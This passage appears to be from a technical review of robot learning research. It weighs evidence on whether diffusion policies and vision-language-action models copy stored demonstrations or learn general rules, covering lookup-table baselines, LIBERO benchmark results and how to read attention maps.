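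The score also depends on how densely the demonstrations cover the task. An error of 1 cm gives a score of 0.9 if the two closest demonstrations are 10 cm apart, but 0.5 if they are 2 cm apart. Adding demonstrations can therefore lower a policy's score even if its accuracy hasn't changed. The score measures only recall, as He and colleagues stress, so a useless movement scores 1 if it matches any demonstration.

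### Results on the robot

At the 30 demonstrated positions, the policy's movements overlapped the recordings almost perfectly. Both accounts predict this, since the training loss rewards it.

The result between demonstrated positions is better evidence. When the cup stood in the middle of four demonstrated positions, the output closely matched one of the four demonstrations. If the positions form a square grid and the movement changes in proportion to the cup's position, an even blend of the four demonstrations would be about 0.71 grid spacings from each. The blend would score about 0.29 when measured against two adjacent demonstrations, so it would be hard to mistake for a copy.

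He et al. attribute the policy's randomness to small variations in its choice of recording. Sampling one scene with many noise seeds would show how often that choice changes.

With distractors in the scene, the score for the closest demonstration stayed near 1, and the score for the second closest was near 0. But the cup was still at a demonstrated position, so a rule that found the cup despite the distractors would also have scored close to 1. In five of the seven tabulated altered scenes, the policy's movement matched the demonstration for the cup's actual position.

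The two remaining scenes, which He and colleagues count among the more severe changes, are more informative because the policy reproduced a demonstration for the wrong cup position. A rule with a meaningless estimate of the cup's position would send the hand to an arbitrary spot, usually between demonstrated positions. On the same idealised grid, a random spot would score about 0.62 on average. So a close match to the wrong recording is hard to explain unless the network has stored whole movements, whatever it computes from the images to choose among them.

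He and colleagues also found that the matches under distractors were concentrated on a single demonstration. They conclude that the policy reverts to "one or two fallback action sequences" when the images are strange. This conclusion needs another control, because if the cup stayed in the same position throughout these tests, the same demonstration was correct every time, and most of the concentration would come from the policy acting correctly. Repeating the cat picture test with the cup at several positions would distinguish the two explanations, since a fallback movement would stay the same while a correct one would follow the cup.

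### Which input selected the movement

The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's image. The wrist camera still showed the real scene, and policies that used the arm's pose still received it. If a policy moved correctly despite these pictures, the wrist image may have been enough.

The arm's pose could also have contributed. If the arm always starts from the same place, its pose carries little information at the start of an attempt. Halfway through a reach, the pose can nearly identify the demonstration, because the 30 recordings lead to 30 different places. A policy could then continue a recorded movement from the pose alone, whatever the cameras showed.

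The similarity score compares only movements, so it would be the same in all these cases. To find out which input matters, a researcher would have to change one input at a time, for instance by swapping in a wrist image recorded with the cup somewhere else. If the movement then went to the cup's position in that image, the wrist image would have determined where it went.

A close match between a generated movement and a recorded demonstration does not prove that the recording caused the movement. The network might have learned to produce the same movement from similar recordings, which researchers could check by removing the matched recording and retraining.

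### One demonstration per position

He and colleagues recorded only one demonstration per position so that the policy would not have to choose between several valid movements. This makes a copy easy to recognise, but it also removes choices that a larger dataset would contain, such as whether to approach the cup from the left or the right. The similarity score would be awkward to use on data with several demonstrations per position, because two nearly identical demonstrations would make the denominator tiny, and even a very accurate movement could get a low score.

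*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the number of recorded actions per observation in an artificial task. Each observation and each action was a list of 16 numbers. The first number of the observation determined four intervals, and the first number of a valid action had to fall in one of them. The other 15 numbers of the action were random.

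These random numbers make the test for copying much stricter than the similarity score. A new, correct action has almost no chance of being close to a recorded one in all 16 numbers, so a close match is almost certainly a copy. The researchers counted an output as retrieved if its distance to the nearest recorded action was at most 5% of the average distance between two of the demonstrator's actions for the same observation. They repeated the count with a looser limit of 25%.

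Three policies were each trained on 1,000 recorded actions, with 1, 10 or 100 actions per observation. When queried on their training observations, all three mostly copied recorded actions. At each observation, the policy trained with one action produced actions only in the interval it had seen there, while the policy trained with 100 produced actions evenly across all four intervals. A policy can therefore produce varied outputs and still be copying its demonstrations.

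On new observations, the policies copied less often as distance from the nearest training observation increased. Copying fell fastest for the policy trained with one action per observation, but that policy still gave essentially the same action every time it was sampled on a given observation. A policy can therefore produce the same movement for a scene every time without copying it from a recording, so consistency alone would be poor evidence of copying in the cup experiment.

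Chew Chia and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in a simulated truck-unloading task. They drew ten samples for the same state of an unfamiliar problem. All ten from a conventionally trained policy approached the same grasp, but those from a policy trained on several actions per state reached three of the four available grasps. A cup dataset with one demonstration per position can't show whether a policy would keep such alternatives.

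### The Action Lookup Table

If a diffusion policy is in effect a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform equally well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder processes both camera images with ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on photographs, and combines the result with the gripper's pose to form a retrieval key.

ALT's contrastive training uses two randomly altered versions of each recorded frame as a matching pair. After training, ALT stores each frame's key along with the frame's place in the demonstrations. When the robot runs, ALT finds the stored key most similar to the current observation's key and outputs the recorded actions that follow the matching frame. If ALT flags the observation as unfamiliar, the robot switches to a safe behaviour.

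For comparison, they also tested a lookup that compares images pixel by pixel. The ALT version in this table uses no pose and flags similarities below 0.75:

| Method | Correct demonstration found | Tasks completed | Time per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise lookup | 100% | 63.3% | about 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | about 2.65 s |
| ALT | 100% | 100% | about 0.009 s |

ALT also takes up only 45.5 MB, compared with 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy, which is a large advantage on a robot with a small computer. Its speed advantage would be smaller over action experts that need only a few denoising steps.

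The pixel-wise lookup found the correct demonstration every time, but the robot failed in more than a third of its attempts. The policy evidently also has to find the right moment within the demonstration, repeatedly, as the arm moves and the images change. He and colleagues do not say what caused the failures, but a comparison of pixels could easily pick a frame slightly too early or too late. ALT also had perfect recall and performed much better without producing any new movement, so the lookup's failures don't show that the task requires one.

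ALT's perfect completion rate was measured at demonstrated cup positions, where replaying the right recording should work. It shows that a lookup is sufficient at those positions, but not whether the diffusion policy contains one. The same limitation applies when k-NN policies do well on larger benchmarks.

He and colleagues go further and describe ALT as "explicitly performing the computation that the Diffusion Policy implicitly learns". Their own results are evidence against this, since ALT found the right demonstration in the two altered scenes where the diffusion policy reproduced the wrong one. The two policies evidently don't use the same key. Their training gives no reason to expect that they would, because the diffusion policy learns from recorded actions, whereas ALT's encoder learns only to recognise frames.

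ALT's success rate depends heavily on its image encoder. According to a machine-written summary of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the later conference version of the work, ALT succeeded 100% of the time at demonstrated positions with a ResNet encoder, but only about 13% to 16% of the time with vision transformers, another common kind of image network. Both versions had access to the stored movements, so the difference came from the key used to look them up.

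The warning is also sensitive to its settings. ALT without pose flagged all seven altered scenes at a threshold of 0.9, but only two at 0.75. He et al. acknowledge that the threshold, contrastive loss and training length all needed careful tuning.

On their project page, He and colleagues show that ALT, with several recordings to choose from, produced three different movements for the same cup location. A system can therefore produce different outputs for one observation without a network that generates actions.

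### Simulated tasks

The cup experiment was the only robot evidence in the first version of the work, from May 2025. A workshop version later that year added Can and Square, two of the simulated Robomimic tasks. For each task, He and colleagues used 196 demonstrations for training and held out four. The average similarity score was 0.88 on Can and 0.82 on Square, and the average distance to the closest demonstration was 2.0 mm on Can and 4.4 mm on Square.

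These numbers are weaker evidence than the cup results. Dividing the distances by one minus the scores suggests that the two closest demonstrations were typically about 17 mm apart on Can and 24 mm on Square (a rough estimate, since the averages of ratios and distances need not match exactly). When demonstrations are this close together, a movement computed by a rule will often be near one of them. A more informative test would be whether the output for a held-out observation is closer to the held-out person's movement or to a training demonstration. He and colleagues plotted comparisons with both sets, but the overall averages don't separate the two sets.

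This also conflicts with Mishra and Manchester's results on Can, where exact copying with 1-NN succeeded in only 2% of attempts, while trained diffusion policies nearly always succeeded. Either trained policies copy on this task but choose what to copy far better than a nearest-neighbour search over object and gripper positions, or the few millimetres by which they depart from the recordings matter for the grasp. A score of 0.88 is compatible with either explanation.

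### The same data with other policies

The conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), adds two policies trained on the same data: Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which outputs a chunk directly instead of denoising it, and GR00T, NVIDIA's pretrained VLA. The paper concludes that the diffusion policy memorises, ACT interpolates but handles unfamiliar scenes poorly, and GR00T interpolates and handles them well. In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation.

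The machine-written summary of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* lists the highest similarity to any demonstration for each series of tests, and identifies the GR00T model as N1.5:

| Scene | Diffusion policy | ACT | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated positions | 0.935 | 0.465 | 0.783 |
| Distractors | 0.837 | 0.278 | 0.798 |
| Interpolation outside the demonstrated area | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.725 |
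| Cup out of range, to the side | 0.838 | 0.428 | 0.463 |
| Cup out of range, to the back | 0.875 | 0.355 | 0.745 |

If the summary reports these figures correctly, they only partly fit the paper's conclusions. ACT scored 0.465 with the cup at demonstrated positions, where a policy that interpolated well would score close to 1 because there is nothing to interpolate. This suggests that ACT's movements were inaccurate. Its low scores elsewhere may have the same cause, so the score can't be used to distinguish a policy that blends demonstrations well from one that copies them badly.

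The interpolation row fits the copying claim least well. The diffusion policy scored 0.690, slightly less than GR00T, although the paper presents the diffusion policy as the one that memorises. If a cup moves at a steady pace along a line between two demonstrations, a copying policy would average 1, while a perfectly interpolating policy would average 0.75, because its score would fall from 1 to 0.5 at the midpoint and then rise back to 1. Other demonstrations near the line could lower the 0.75, so 0.690 is about what interpolation might produce.

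Averaging the score could also hide exact copies at most cup positions and very poor movements at a few. Plotting the score against the cup's position would distinguish copying from interpolation. A copying policy's score would stay near 1 as the policy switched abruptly from one recording to the other, while an interpolating policy's score would form a V.

Once the cup was out of range, the diffusion policy's score rose again, to 0.838 and 0.875. In the two-cup example, copying and kernel averaging both score close to 1 beyond the last demonstration, while the linear rule drops to 0.60. The rise is stronger evidence against an extrapolating rule than for copying over kernel averaging. Even the evidence against the rule is limited, because if the cup is outside the fixed camera's view, the policy may lack the position that a rule would need.

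The comparison with GR00T shows that the 30 demonstrations alone do not determine how a policy behaves. The paper attributes the difference in behavior to GR00T's pretraining, which is plausible, but GR00T also differs from the diffusion policy in size and architecture. Testing a version of GR00T without pretraining would help isolate the effect of pretraining.

### How the result depends on scale

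He et al. write that ALT will probably not scale well to large datasets because it has to search more stored frames. They also think diffusion policies trained on much more data may begin to generalise over actions, though they considered this still beyond the state of the art.

Their tests on artificial data suggest that the spacing of training points affects copying even within one dataset. Large networks trained on a small set of points from an ellipse often reproduced isolated points, but filled in the curve where the points lay close together. By analogy, a policy could copy demonstrations where they are sparse on the table and interpolate between them where they are dense. A single similarity score for the whole workspace would not show where each happens.

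When Chew Chia and colleagues enlarged their artificial dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 recorded actions, the policy trained with one action per observation almost stopped copying. It now used all four intervals and followed the demonstrator's distribution as closely as policies trained with 10 or 100 actions per observation. It had seen only one action for each observation, so it must have combined information from different observations. Only one of the 16 numbers in each observation mattered in this task, and camera images vary in many more ways, so 100,000 is not a threshold that carries over to robots.

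## Replacing the network with a retrieval policy

The Action Lookup Table that He and colleagues built chose among 30 demonstrations of one grasp. Grachev and colleagues tried a lookup on a much larger problem, the 40 LIBERO tasks. Their k-NN policy succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts without policy training, compared with 97.7% for π0.5. As with the Action Lookup Table, that score alone doesn't show that the trained network works by retrieval.

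### Earlier lookup policies

The method goes back to VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbors). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a robot that opened cabinet doors. An image network first learned to represent the demonstration frames without seeing any actions. For each new image, VINN found the nearest frames and averaged their actions, giving closer frames more weight. With 71 demonstrations, the robot opened the door in 80% of 30 attempts. A network trained to predict actions from the same kind of representation succeeded 53.3% of the time.

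VINN did badly on fine manipulation. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, VINN passed a cube from one simulated arm to the other in 3% of attempts, compared with 86% for ACT. VINN returned one action at a time, and it improved when the researchers made it return the next several recorded actions, but ACT still did much better. *REGENT* (2024) describes an even simpler agent, "Retrieve and Play", which copies the action of the single nearest state.

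### Building the policy

Grachev and colleagues started from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations and stored every second frame, which gave about 137,000 entries. Each entry holds an observation and the action chunk that followed it. To compare the current observation $q$ with entry $i$, the policy adds up several distances:

$$d(q,i)=\sum_r \frac{w_r}{s_r}\,d_r(q,i)$$

The index $r$ runs over camera images, robot state, instruction, time since the start of the episode and recent history. The scale $s_r$ is typically a median distance between stored entries, which makes distances in centimetres comparable with distances between image features. The weight $w_r$ sets how much each kind of information counts. The image features come from ResNet-18, without further training, in a 4 × 4 grid that roughly preserves the positions of objects. The history term compares an earlier observation with the frame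 equally far back in the candidate demonstration. This helps when a gripper looks the same moving down as moving back up.

The policy then takes the $k$ nearest entries, at most one from each demonstration, and averages their chunks $a_i$:

$$\pi(q)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,a_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(-\frac{d(q,i)}{T\,\bar d}\right)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean distance of the $k$ neighbours and $T$ controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate. Without the limit of one entry per demonstration, most neighbours could be nearly identical frames from a single recording.

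This is almost pure neighbour mixing, like Mishra and Manchester's closed-form policy but without noise or denoising. As a side effect of dividing by $\bar d$, the weights stay the same if every distance doubles. The policy therefore weights its nearest neighbours just as strongly in a scene unlike anything in memory as in a familiar one.

The retrieval policy has three versions. The plain lookup uses only the images, searches only demonstrations of the instructed task, averages 8 neighbours and executes the whole action chunk before searching again. The multimodal lookup searches all demonstrations with the full distance and averages 13 neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours whose movement differs from the dominant one. It searches again at every control step and blends the overlapping predictions. The third version adds a learned retrieval key.

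### Results on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Grachev and colleagues ran the lookups and nine public VLAs through the same 2,000 LIBERO rollouts and the same 420 altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus. These are the success rates, in percent, of the three lookups and three of the VLAs (SmolVLA is a small open model with a flow-matching action expert):

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | LIBERO average | LIBERO-Plus average |
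|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup | 90.4 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 74.2 | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| Multimodal lookup | 88.0 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| Lookup with learned key | 90.6 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 81.7 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| SmolVLA | 78.8 | 92.2 | 88.0 | 69.6 | 82.2 | 27.9 |
| π0 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 45.2 | 71.9 | 42.9 |

On the Object and Goal suites, the multimodal lookup is level with π0.5. Most of the difference comes from Spatial and Long.

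On LIBERO-Plus, the multimodal lookup beat seven of the nine VLAs. Its score corresponds to 346 successes out of 420, close to MolmoAct2 in second place (347) and GR00T N1.7 in fourth (337). Its score also fell less than any VLA's from LIBERO to LIBERO-Plus, by 9.3 points compared with 12.2 for π0.5.

Grachev and colleagues tested public checkpoints of π0 and SmolVLA as released, so the lookup's wins over them need a caveat. *VLA-Δ* (2026) lists published LIBERO scores of 94.2% for π0 and 88.8% for SmolVLA. The lookup would still beat SmolVLA's published score, but not π0's. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports only 67.3% for SmolVLA in another evaluation, so scores for nominally the same model vary a great deal.

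A second possible problem with the comparison is that Grachev and colleagues tuned the lookup on ten of the 50 starting states they later used for testing, since LIBERO has no separate validation scenes. The lookup scored 91.6% on the other 40, so the tuning hardly inflated the result.

The multimodal lookup and π0.5 also had different patterns of failure, which the averages don't show. When the robot started in an altered pose, the lookup succeeded in 58% of scenes and π0.5 in 78%. With an altered object layout, the scores were 67% and 83%. But the lookup did better with reworded instructions (98% against 92%) and noisy images (92% against 83%). Each category has only 60 scenes, so differences of this size are suggestive at best. They are in the expected direction, though, since a new starting pose or a moved object is more likely to require a movement that nobody demonstrated.

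X-VLA shows nearly the opposite pattern from the lookup. It scored 83% on altered starting poses but only 7% on altered camera views, where the lookup scored 73%. This suggests that X-VLA works differently, though part of the difference may come from its use of absolute hand positions as actions. Replaying stored absolute positions would bring a displaced arm back to the demonstrated path, while replaying stored relative movements would leave it displaced.

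### Which parts of the lookup matter

When the multimodal policy used only the nearest demonstration, its success fell from 91.7% to 78.6%. Two neighbours gave 85.2%, four gave 89.4%, and anything from 8 to 32 stayed within about two points of the full policy. Copying is therefore enough for most LIBERO rollouts, and mixing is enough for a good part of the remainder. (Even the single-neighbour version wasn't a pure replay, since it still blended successive predictions.)

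Replacing the ResNet features with raw 16 × 16 pixels cut success to 57.2% overall and to zero on LIBERO-Object, whose tasks share a scene with several small objects. Keeping only a tenth of the demonstrations cut overall success to 77.4%. Removing the robot's state, the history or the time changed the result by less than half a percentage point, evidently because the images already carried most of that information.

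Removing the instruction reduced success from 97.6% to 8.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. On LIBERO-Object, success stayed at 99.6% because the scene alone is enough to identify the task, so a high score on that suite is not evidence that a policy uses its instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* also found that the success of a trained VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, hardly changed on the Object suite when it received a blank instruction.

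### Local Action Consistency

Running thousands of rollouts to evaluate a retrieval key is slow, so Grachev and colleagues propose an offline measure, *Local Action Consistency* (LAC). It asks whether frames that are close in the key also have similar actions. For a held-out demonstration frame $q$ with action chunk $a_q$,

$$\mathrm{LAC@}k(q)=1-\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(q)}\|a_q-a_i\|^2}{\frac{1}{|C(q)|}\sum_{j\in C(q)}\|a_q-a_j\|^2}$$

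where $N_k(q)$ contains the $k$ nearest entries and $C(q)$ all entries from the same task. If the neighbours' chunks differ from the true chunk by 2 on average, and those of the whole task by 10, LAC is 0.8. A key that did no better than picking random frames of the task would score about 0.

Among keys not trained on the held-out demonstrations, LAC correlated with the lookup's success on LIBERO (r = 0.78), but it did not reliably rank keys of similar quality. Grachev and colleagues also trained a linear projection of the ResNet features to increase LAC, and they credit it with raising success from 88.7% to 93.0%. However, the 88.7% is for the plain lookup, and according to their methods section, the learned-key version also uses the multimodal policy's retrieval and execution. Compared with that policy, the learned key raised success by only 1.3 points on LIBERO and slightly lowered it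 on LIBERO-Plus. It did help with altered cameras, where success reached 88%.

A known weakness of offline retrieval measures is that they use frames from successful demonstrations. *When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gave a VLA retrieved demonstrations as extra input. On expert frames, its three similarity-based methods found entries from the right task more than 80% of the time. On the states the policy reached, this fell to between 39% and 52%. The method with the best offline ranking had the lowest success rate of the three, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

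Pari and colleagues had already seen an extreme case, in which image features that were not fine-tuned on the door recordings gave an action error only about 7% higher than VINN's, but the robot never opened a door when using them.

A high LAC also wouldn't show which account is right, because we would expect a network that computes actions by a rule to place scenes that need the same action close together.

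### How closely VLA actions follow the demonstrations

Grachev and colleagues next compared the plain lookup's predictions with the action chunks each VLA produced at the states in its rollouts. They measured the match with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average chunk. $R^2$ ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across eight VLAs. The same lookup reached 0.78 on human chunks from held-out demonstrations, so five of the eight VLAs were more predictable from the demonstrations than a person was.

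A learned rule could also produce this result, so it doesn't strongly support retrieval. Each human demonstration contains some variation unrelated to the scene, which no lookup can predict. Suppose 85% of the variance in human chunks depends on the scene, 15% is individual variation, and the lookup's own error adds another 7%. The lookup then scores $1-0.22=0.78$ on humans. It would score $1-0.07/0.85\approx0.92$ on a policy that computed the scene-dependent part perfectly, by whatever means. We would therefore expect any policy that has averaged out the demonstrators' quirks to agree with the lookup more than a human does. The human and VLA values also come from different states, the human reference from demonstration states and the VLA values from states the VLAs reached themselves.

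A second comparison fits the copying claim less well. For each VLA chunk, Grachev and colleagues found the nearest training chunk from the same task. The median squared error between the two was 0.62 to 0.99 times the error for held-out human chunks matched to training chunks in the same way. If a VLA reproduced stored chunks, this ratio should be close to 0, apart from small errors due to timing. The result is consistent with either mixing or a rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the near-exact copies He and colleagues reported for their cup policy.

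### Using a VLA's own backbone as the key

So far, the lookup has used a separate image network. Grachev and colleagues also ran the plain lookup with a key from inside each VLA. They passed the frames through its backbone, took the activations for the image patches at one layer and averaged them into a 2 × 2 grid per camera. They did this before and after *fine-tuning*, the further training on LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent:

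| VLA | LIBERO: full VLA | LIBERO: lookup before | LIBERO: lookup after | LIBERO-Plus: full VLA | LIBERO-Plus: lookup before | LIBERO-Plus: lookup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 60.5 | 65.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 81.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 (frozen backbone) | 94.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 80.2 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 49.3 | 65.7 |
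| Evo-1 | 95.4 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 71.4 | 35.5 | 72.6 |
| X-VLA | 94.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 78.1 |
| π0 | 71.9 | 86.9 | 17.9 | 42.9 | 56.7 | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 27.9 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6 | 86.6 | 95.0 | 25.7 | 58.3 | 74.0 |

Fine-tuning made the backbone's features a better retrieval key for five of eight models on LIBERO and seven of eight on LIBERO-Plus. If the action expert only looked up the nearest demonstrations in this feature space and mixed their action chunks, the full VLA should do about as well as the lookup. Two of the models don't fit this prediction, with one doing much better than the lookup and the other much worse.

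After fine-tuning, the lookup on π0's backbone succeeded in 17.9% of rollouts, compared with 71.9% for the full model. The backbone's representations had collapsed into one cluster per task. The nearest frame still came from the right task but tended to be from the wrong moment, and LAC fell to 0.55, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for every other key. An action expert that relied on closeness in this space would have retrieved the same unsuitable chunks, so π0's action expert must have obtained the missing information in some other way.

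With SmolVLA, the lookup was the better policy. On LIBERO-Plus it reached 69.3% using SmolVLA's backbone, and the full model reached 27.9%. If the action expert had performed this lookup, it would have succeeded more than twice as often. Grachev and colleagues conclude that the action-generating part of such models leaves useful information in the backbone unused. (The gap is even larger for π0-FAST, but that model generates actions as a sequence of discrete tokens and has no denoising action expert.)

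The results across all nine models don't support the prediction either. The rank correlation between the performance of the lookup on a model's fine-tuned backbone and that of its full policy is 0.03 on LIBERO and −0.09 on LIBERO-Plus. Nine models is a small sample, but there is no sign that models whose backbones provide better lookup keys are better VLAs.

How much this refutes depends on how well the tested key represents what the action expert receives, and there it has several weaknesses:

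- **One layer.** Grachev and colleagues chose the layer with the best average prediction before and after fine-tuning. For π0, a layer that was excellent before and poor afterwards could win. According to Black and colleagues, π0's action expert interacts with the backbone through the self-attention layers, so it isn't limited to any single one.
- **Averaged image patches.** A 2 × 2 grid discards detail about where objects are. This can't be the whole explanation for π0, since the same grid gave 86.9% before fine-tuning.
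- **No robot state.** In π0, proprioception goes straight to the action expert, and the plain lookup doesn't use it. The multimodal lookup barely needed it, but its images already indicated the moment in the task. With π0's collapsed key, the arm's pose could matter much more.
- **A fixed distance.** The lookup gives every standardised feature equal influence. An action expert can learn to amplify a few informative features, and comparing demonstrations after doing so would still be retrieval.

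The plain lookup also searches only demonstrations of the instructed task. This makes π0's result more striking, since the lookup failed even with the task given, but it gives the lookup an advantage over SmolVLA, which has to infer the task from the instruction. SmolVLA scored 11.4% on the Goal scenes of LIBERO-Plus, close to the 8.8% that the multimodal lookup scored on ordinary LIBERO-Goal without using the instruction. Some of SmolVLA's failures may therefore be competent movements for the wrong task.

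The results are evidence against the claim that action experts look up demonstrations by the similarity of these averaged image features. The action expert could still use a lookup with a key it builds from several layers and the robot's state. To test that, a researcher could fit a key to everything the action expert receives and check whether the lookup predicts the VLA's action chunks in scenes where the VLA fails. SmolVLA's failures on LIBERO-Plus would be a good place to start, because an action expert that retrieves should produce recognisable pieces of the wrong demonstrations there.

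### A cache that replaces the action expert

*ActionCache* (Oi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) replaced the action expert more directly, to make VLAs faster. It used the same fine-tuned π0.5 checkpoint as Grachev and colleagues. To form the key, a fixed random projection compresses the backbone's complete output to 500 numbers. The memory holds chunks that π0.5 generated in earlier successful rollouts. If the best match is similar enough, the robot executes the stored chunk without denoising. Otherwise, the action expert runs as usual.

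On LIBERO, the cache supplied the chunk 87.7% of the time, and success fell only from 97.1% to 92.1%. The lookup on π0.5's backbone in the table above reached 81.8%, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Oi and colleagues stored different chunks and could fall back on the action expert for difficult observations. Their results also depended heavily on the choice of key. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, with the cache answering nearly every query, 34.7% of rollouts succeeded when the key came from the backbone's output and 7.3% when it came from the input. The full π0.5 succeeded in 38.8%. Much of the processing that groups together scenes calling for the same action evidently happens inside the backbone.

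ActionCache also shows that a network doesn't necessarily retrieve just because retrieval performs as well. The stored action chunks are π0.5's own outputs, so the cache would work however π0.5 had produced them. Even if π0.5 computed every reach by a perfect rule, reusing the results in similar scenes would still succeed. A working cache shows that similar scenes need similar actions, which is a fact about the task.

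### What a strong lookup means for a benchmark

For the same reason, the difference between the VLA's score and the lookup's doesn't measure generalisation. The lookup's 91.7% doesn't mean that π0.5 relied on memorisation in 91.7% of the rollouts, since a policy that had learned a rule would also succeed in the easy ones. A lookup can also score higher than 91.7%. With π0-FAST's fine-tuned backbone as its key, the plain lookup reached 95.0%, less than three points below π0.5.

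That makes it hard to tell action experts apart using LIBERO. *MambaAct* (2026) replaced π0.5's action expert of 311.5 million parameters with one of 29.7 million, and average success rose from 96.7% to 97.8%. This result is useful to someone who wants a cheaper robot, but it gives little evidence of whether either action expert has learned a rule.

Grachev and colleagues recommend reporting a retrieval baseline next to every VLA score. The baseline would be most useful if reported for each scene, because a VLA's successes in scenes where the lookup fails need an explanation other than retrieval. It would also help to repeat the comparison with fewer demonstrations. With a tenth of them, the multimodal lookup's success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 81.4% to 48.6%. A VLA fine-tuned on the same tenth should show a similar drop if it mixes neighbours, and a smaller one if it has learned a rule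 that holds between them, although its pretraining on other robot data could also reduce the drop.

The paper cautions that its results may not generalise to other benchmarks, because LIBERO covers its scenes densely with demonstrations, which favours a lookup, and most LIBERO-Plus alterations leave the original movement usable. It suggests testing on benchmarks with sparser demonstrations and new object placements, such as LIBERO-PRO, where averaging recorded chunks may no longer produce the movement the task needs.

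## Reading attention to images, language and proprioception

If an action expert looked up demonstrations, it would have to build its retrieval key from its inputs. The lookups on VLA backbones tested one such key, made from averaged image features, but an action expert can also use the instruction and proprioception. Researchers often record its attention weights to try to find out which inputs it uses.

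Attention is the operation that moves information between *tokens*, the vectors in which a transformer represents its inputs. In a VLA, a token may stand for a patch of an image, a piece of a word or one future action. For each token $i$ that receives information, the network computes a query $q_i$. For each token $j$ that it can read, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Then

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{out}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

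where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one for each $i$. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in *heads*, that each compute their own queries, keys and values.

### How observations reach the action expert

The convolutional version of Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy has no attention map over its observations to inspect, because it doesn't give objects such as the cup and the tablecloth separate tokens. It joins the image features and the proprioception into one vector, and each block of the network uses that vector to scale and shift its internal features.

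Wulff and Cangelosi describe 32 layers in GR00T N1.7 that alternate between cross-attention, in which action tokens read the backbone's output, and self-attention within the action expert. By default, a mask lets the action tokens read language only in every fourth layer, so zero attention to language in any other layer doesn't indicate that the policy ignores its instruction.

In π0.5, the action expert and the backbone share their attention layers. At each of 18 layers, an action token can attend to the backbone's image and language tokens and to all the other action tokens. The backbone's tokens can't attend to the action tokens, so their keys and values don't depend on the noisy action chunk. The policy computes these keys and values once per observation and reuses them at all ten denoising steps. The policies in *VLAFlow* (2026) also let every action token attend to a stored set of the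 backbone's keys and values. In such a design, an image patch's key stays the same between denoising steps, so any change in attention to the patch must come from the action tokens, whose queries change and whose own keys take some of the attention.

### Where proprioception enters

Policies also differ in how they receive the robot's state. π0 and GR00T N1 pass it directly to the action expert. π0.5 writes it into the prompt as text, according to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). SmolVLA turns it into a single token alongside the image and language tokens.

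| Policy | Form of the robot's state | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | Embedding | Action expert |
| GR00T N1 | Embedding | Action expert |
| π0.5 | Numbers written as text | Backbone, in the prompt |
| SmolVLA | One token | Beside the image and language tokens |

For π0.5, the label "language" is ambiguous because the robot's state is also written as text. Zhao and colleagues' version sorts each of 16 state values into one of 256 bins and writes the results as about 66 text tokens. An attention map that divides the tokens into images and language would count these state tokens as language.

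Information also spreads between tokens inside the backbone. Zhao and colleagues trained a variant of π0.5 that received the state as one extra backbone token, then switched that token off. This changed the image tokens in the last six backbone layers by 19.6% of their size on average. An action expert that reads only image tokens can therefore still receive proprioception through them, so attention to image tokens does not by itself show that the expert uses visual information.

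### Recording the weights

To make an attention map, a researcher runs the policy on an observation and saves the weights for every layer $\ell$, head $h$ and denoising time $t$. The share that the $H$ action tokens give to a group of inputs $G$, such as all image tokens, is

$$S_G(\ell,h,t)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in G}A^{(\ell,h,t)}_{ij}$$

A token group's share of attention means little unless it is compared with the share the group would get if attention were uniform. With 512 image tokens and one state token, uniform attention gives the state token 1/513, or about 0.2%. If the state token actually gets 2%, that is about ten times its uniform share, even though the image tokens get the other 98%.

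The baseline, which assumes evenly spread attention, should count only the tokens that each action token can attend to. In π0.5, all 50 action tokens can attend to one another, so the first and last would together receive 4% of the attention within the chunk. In SmolVLA, where an action token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, they would receive 6.25%.

### High attention to uninformative tokens

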